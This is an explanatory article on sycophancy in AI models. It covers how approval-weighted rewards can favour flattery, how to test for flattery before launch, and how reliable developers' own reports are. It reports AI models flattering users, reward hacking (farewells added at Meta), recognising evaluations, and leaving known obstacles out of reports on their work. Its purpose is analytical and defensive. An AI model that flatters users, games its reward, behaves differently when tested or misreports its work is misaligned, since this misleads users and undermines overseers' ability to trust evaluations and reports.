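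A developer that still wants to train on approval can give it a small weight, cap it, or count it only when the answer is already helpful. The invented scores below are for four answers to the woman with the café plan. Each total is helpfulness plus the weight times predicted approval.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Predicted approval | Weight 0.8 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.8, approval capped at 0.5 | Weight 0.8, only if helpfulness is at least 0.7 |
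|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and kind | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.20 | **0.85** | **1.20** | 1.20 |
| Honest and blunt | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.04 | 0.83 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Flattering, with one real criticism | 0.72 | 0.95 | **1.48** | 0.82 | 1.12 | **1.48** |
| Flattering throughout | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.26 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

With a large weight and no other limit, both flattering answers score higher than both honest ones. With either the small weight or the cap, the kind, honest answer ranks first. The helpfulness condition removes the worst answer, but the answer with a single criticism just passes the threshold and ranks first. Raising the threshold to 0.75 would fix this case, but a developer can't set it that precisely for every question.

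A small weight on predicted approval protects users from a trick only if the trick lowers the helpfulness score. Adding "bye" to an otherwise unchanged answer may not lower that score, and then any weight above zero favours the farewell. That fits what happened at Meta, where farewells nearly tripled at a weight of 0.1. With the cap, if an honest answer contains bad news and has a predicted approval of 0.2, the assistant can still gain by flattering the user until predicted approval reaches 0.5.

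Han and colleagues suggest that the helpfulness condition could fix the farewells, since a good helpfulness model would accept "bye" at the end of a conversation and reject it in the middle. They also suggest hard limits on reward hacking. They tested neither, so the only published evidence from Meta is about weights. A cautious developer would start with a weight of zero, raise it in small steps and compare each version with the zero-weight one on the survey kept out of training.

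Before any of this, the team can check what its reward model rewards. Meta's engineers made sure that the hearts model didn't score longer answers much higher. A team could check for a similar bias toward praise by taking 1,000 ordinary answers, adding a compliment to each and scoring them again. If the scores rise on average, training on them will produce compliments.

### Test for flattery before launch

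Users often like flattery, so the team should test for it directly before deciding whether to launch. A simple test gives the assistant the same café plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a rival's. If the assistant finds serious faults only in the rival's plan, a reviewer can spot the flattery without being an expert on cafés. The team should repeat the test in long conversations and with memory switched on, because OpenAI has seen memory make the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases.

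The team should set a limit on the rate of flattering answers in advance and require the whole 95% interval to fall below it. If 25 of 500 answers are flattering, the rate is 5%, but the interval runs from about 3% to 7%, so the version hasn't yet passed a limit of 6%. The team should also compare every version with one fixed reference, since comparing each with the last would let small increases accumulate.

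Such a test can fail if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. A team can partly address this by using ordinary conversations. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimated how often it would produce forbidden content from a sample of de-identified user traffic. The same method could estimate the rate of flattery, which a team could check again after launch. If real conversations contain much more flattery than the test did, or experienced testers dislike a version that passed, the test is missing something.

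### What developers report, and who has checked

After the GPT-4o rollback in 2025, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It promised to block launches over behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception and personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an opt-in testing phase, which should help find faults but can't replace a random sample because the testers are volunteers.

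OpenAI stopped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 over the model's behaviour, specifically "staying within scope and authorization" and how it reported its work to users, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). This shows that the company will give up a release date over behaviour, but not that it would do so over a sycophancy score alone. In the system card for the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI acknowledged that the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Measuring user approval would probably miss this, because users can't mark down an answer for an obstacle they never hear about.

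The published rates come mostly from OpenAI's own tests:

| Measure | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy score on test prompts | GPT-4o: 14.5 | GPT-5 main: 5.2; GPT-5 thinking: 4 |
| Sycophancy in early A/B tests, GPT-5 main | | 69% lower for free users, 75% lower for paid users |
| Responses that fall short in sensitive conversations | | 65–80% fewer after an October 2025 update |
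| Responses that follow policy in long simulated conversations about self-harm | 86% | about 99% |

The first row is from *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* and the second from *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, both on Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results. The third is from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and the last from Digital Trends. OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds fits the A/B tests and the thinking model, but the main model's score on the test prompts fell by 64%, slightly less than two-thirds. The A/B figures give only relative changes, so they don't show how common flattery was before.

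Outside studies have confirmed the direction of some of these improvements but not the percentages. The studies, by university researchers and Transluce, tested GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol and looked at broader safety questions. Outsiders can't repeat the A/B tests without access to OpenAI's users.

There is also evidence in the other direction. Губайловский reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* that Stanford researchers tracked known weaknesses of language models over time. Almost half disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, but the tendency to agree with users was one of three that got worse. The finding is about models in general, so it can be true even if OpenAI's models improved. But it makes a company's comparison with GPT-4o less reassuring, because GPT-4o was unusually easy to beat.

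More recent system cards give a reviewer less information. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the chapters on model safety, health, hallucinations and alignment have no section named after sycophancy, though tests under other headings may cover it. They do include mental-health conversations with difficult simulated users and a test on cases that users had flagged. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes its results on user wellbeing as broadly comparable to those of Claude Opus 5, which is useful only to someone who knows how well Opus 5 did. OpenAI also warned in its August update on GPT-5.6 that scores from different cards are generally not directly comparable, because the tests and graders change. A reviewer should therefore ask for old and new models' results on the same test.

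A promise of long-term satisfaction is the hardest kind to check. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily, but didn't explain how it would measure it. Han and colleagues name retention, engagement and trust as long-term satisfaction measures that Meta might train on later. Retention and engagement measure use, so when a company says it optimises for long-term satisfaction, a reviewer should ask which survey question, if any, it uses to measure that.

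### What this costs

To follow up, the team also has to keep a link between a person and a conversation, possibly for weeks. De-identified traffic protects users better, but the team can't ask an anonymous user how the talk with her husband went. A reminder that mentions the talk could do harm if it appears on her phone while her husband is holding it. The team can reduce these risks by asking for consent, using neutral wording, showing the question only inside the app and storing the type of advice instead of the transcript. Each precaution will reduce the number of replies, and people with the most sensitive problems will probably decline most often.

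Someone also has to decide whose considered judgement counts. OpenAI faced this choice with MentalHealthBench, a set of 1,215 synthetic conversations. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* reports that more than 80 psychologists and psychiatrists helped write the scoring criteria. Forty-four adults who had used AI for emotional support also gave their views, but only on the non-acute conversations. OpenAI concluded that these views complement clinical guidance but can't replace it. OpenAI built the test, graded responses with its own GPT-5.6 Sol and published the results, so the scores aren't an independent clinical validation.

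Clinicians should have the final say in an emergency, where a person's safety matters much more than whether she approves of the answer. But 53.5% of the conversations are non-acute, and many everyday questions about relationships or stress have no clinically correct answer. For these, experts could reasonably set minimum standards of accuracy and safety, and users could choose among the answers that meet them. Forty-four people are too few to show how such choices vary between countries or age groups.

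In 2025 OpenAI also said it was exploring "broader, democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behaviour. A vote would make the default depend less on the company's staff, but it could still give everyone the level of warmth that the majority prefers. Users who want something else would need a setting that later updates don't override without notice.

Even one person's judgement can change over time. The woman with the café plan might resent an honest review on Monday, be grateful for it in a month, and wonder a year later whether she should have opened the café anyway. A survey can't determine which of those answers is the real one. The developer has to decide which date's answer will count before seeing the results, because otherwise they could pick whichever answer favours the new version.
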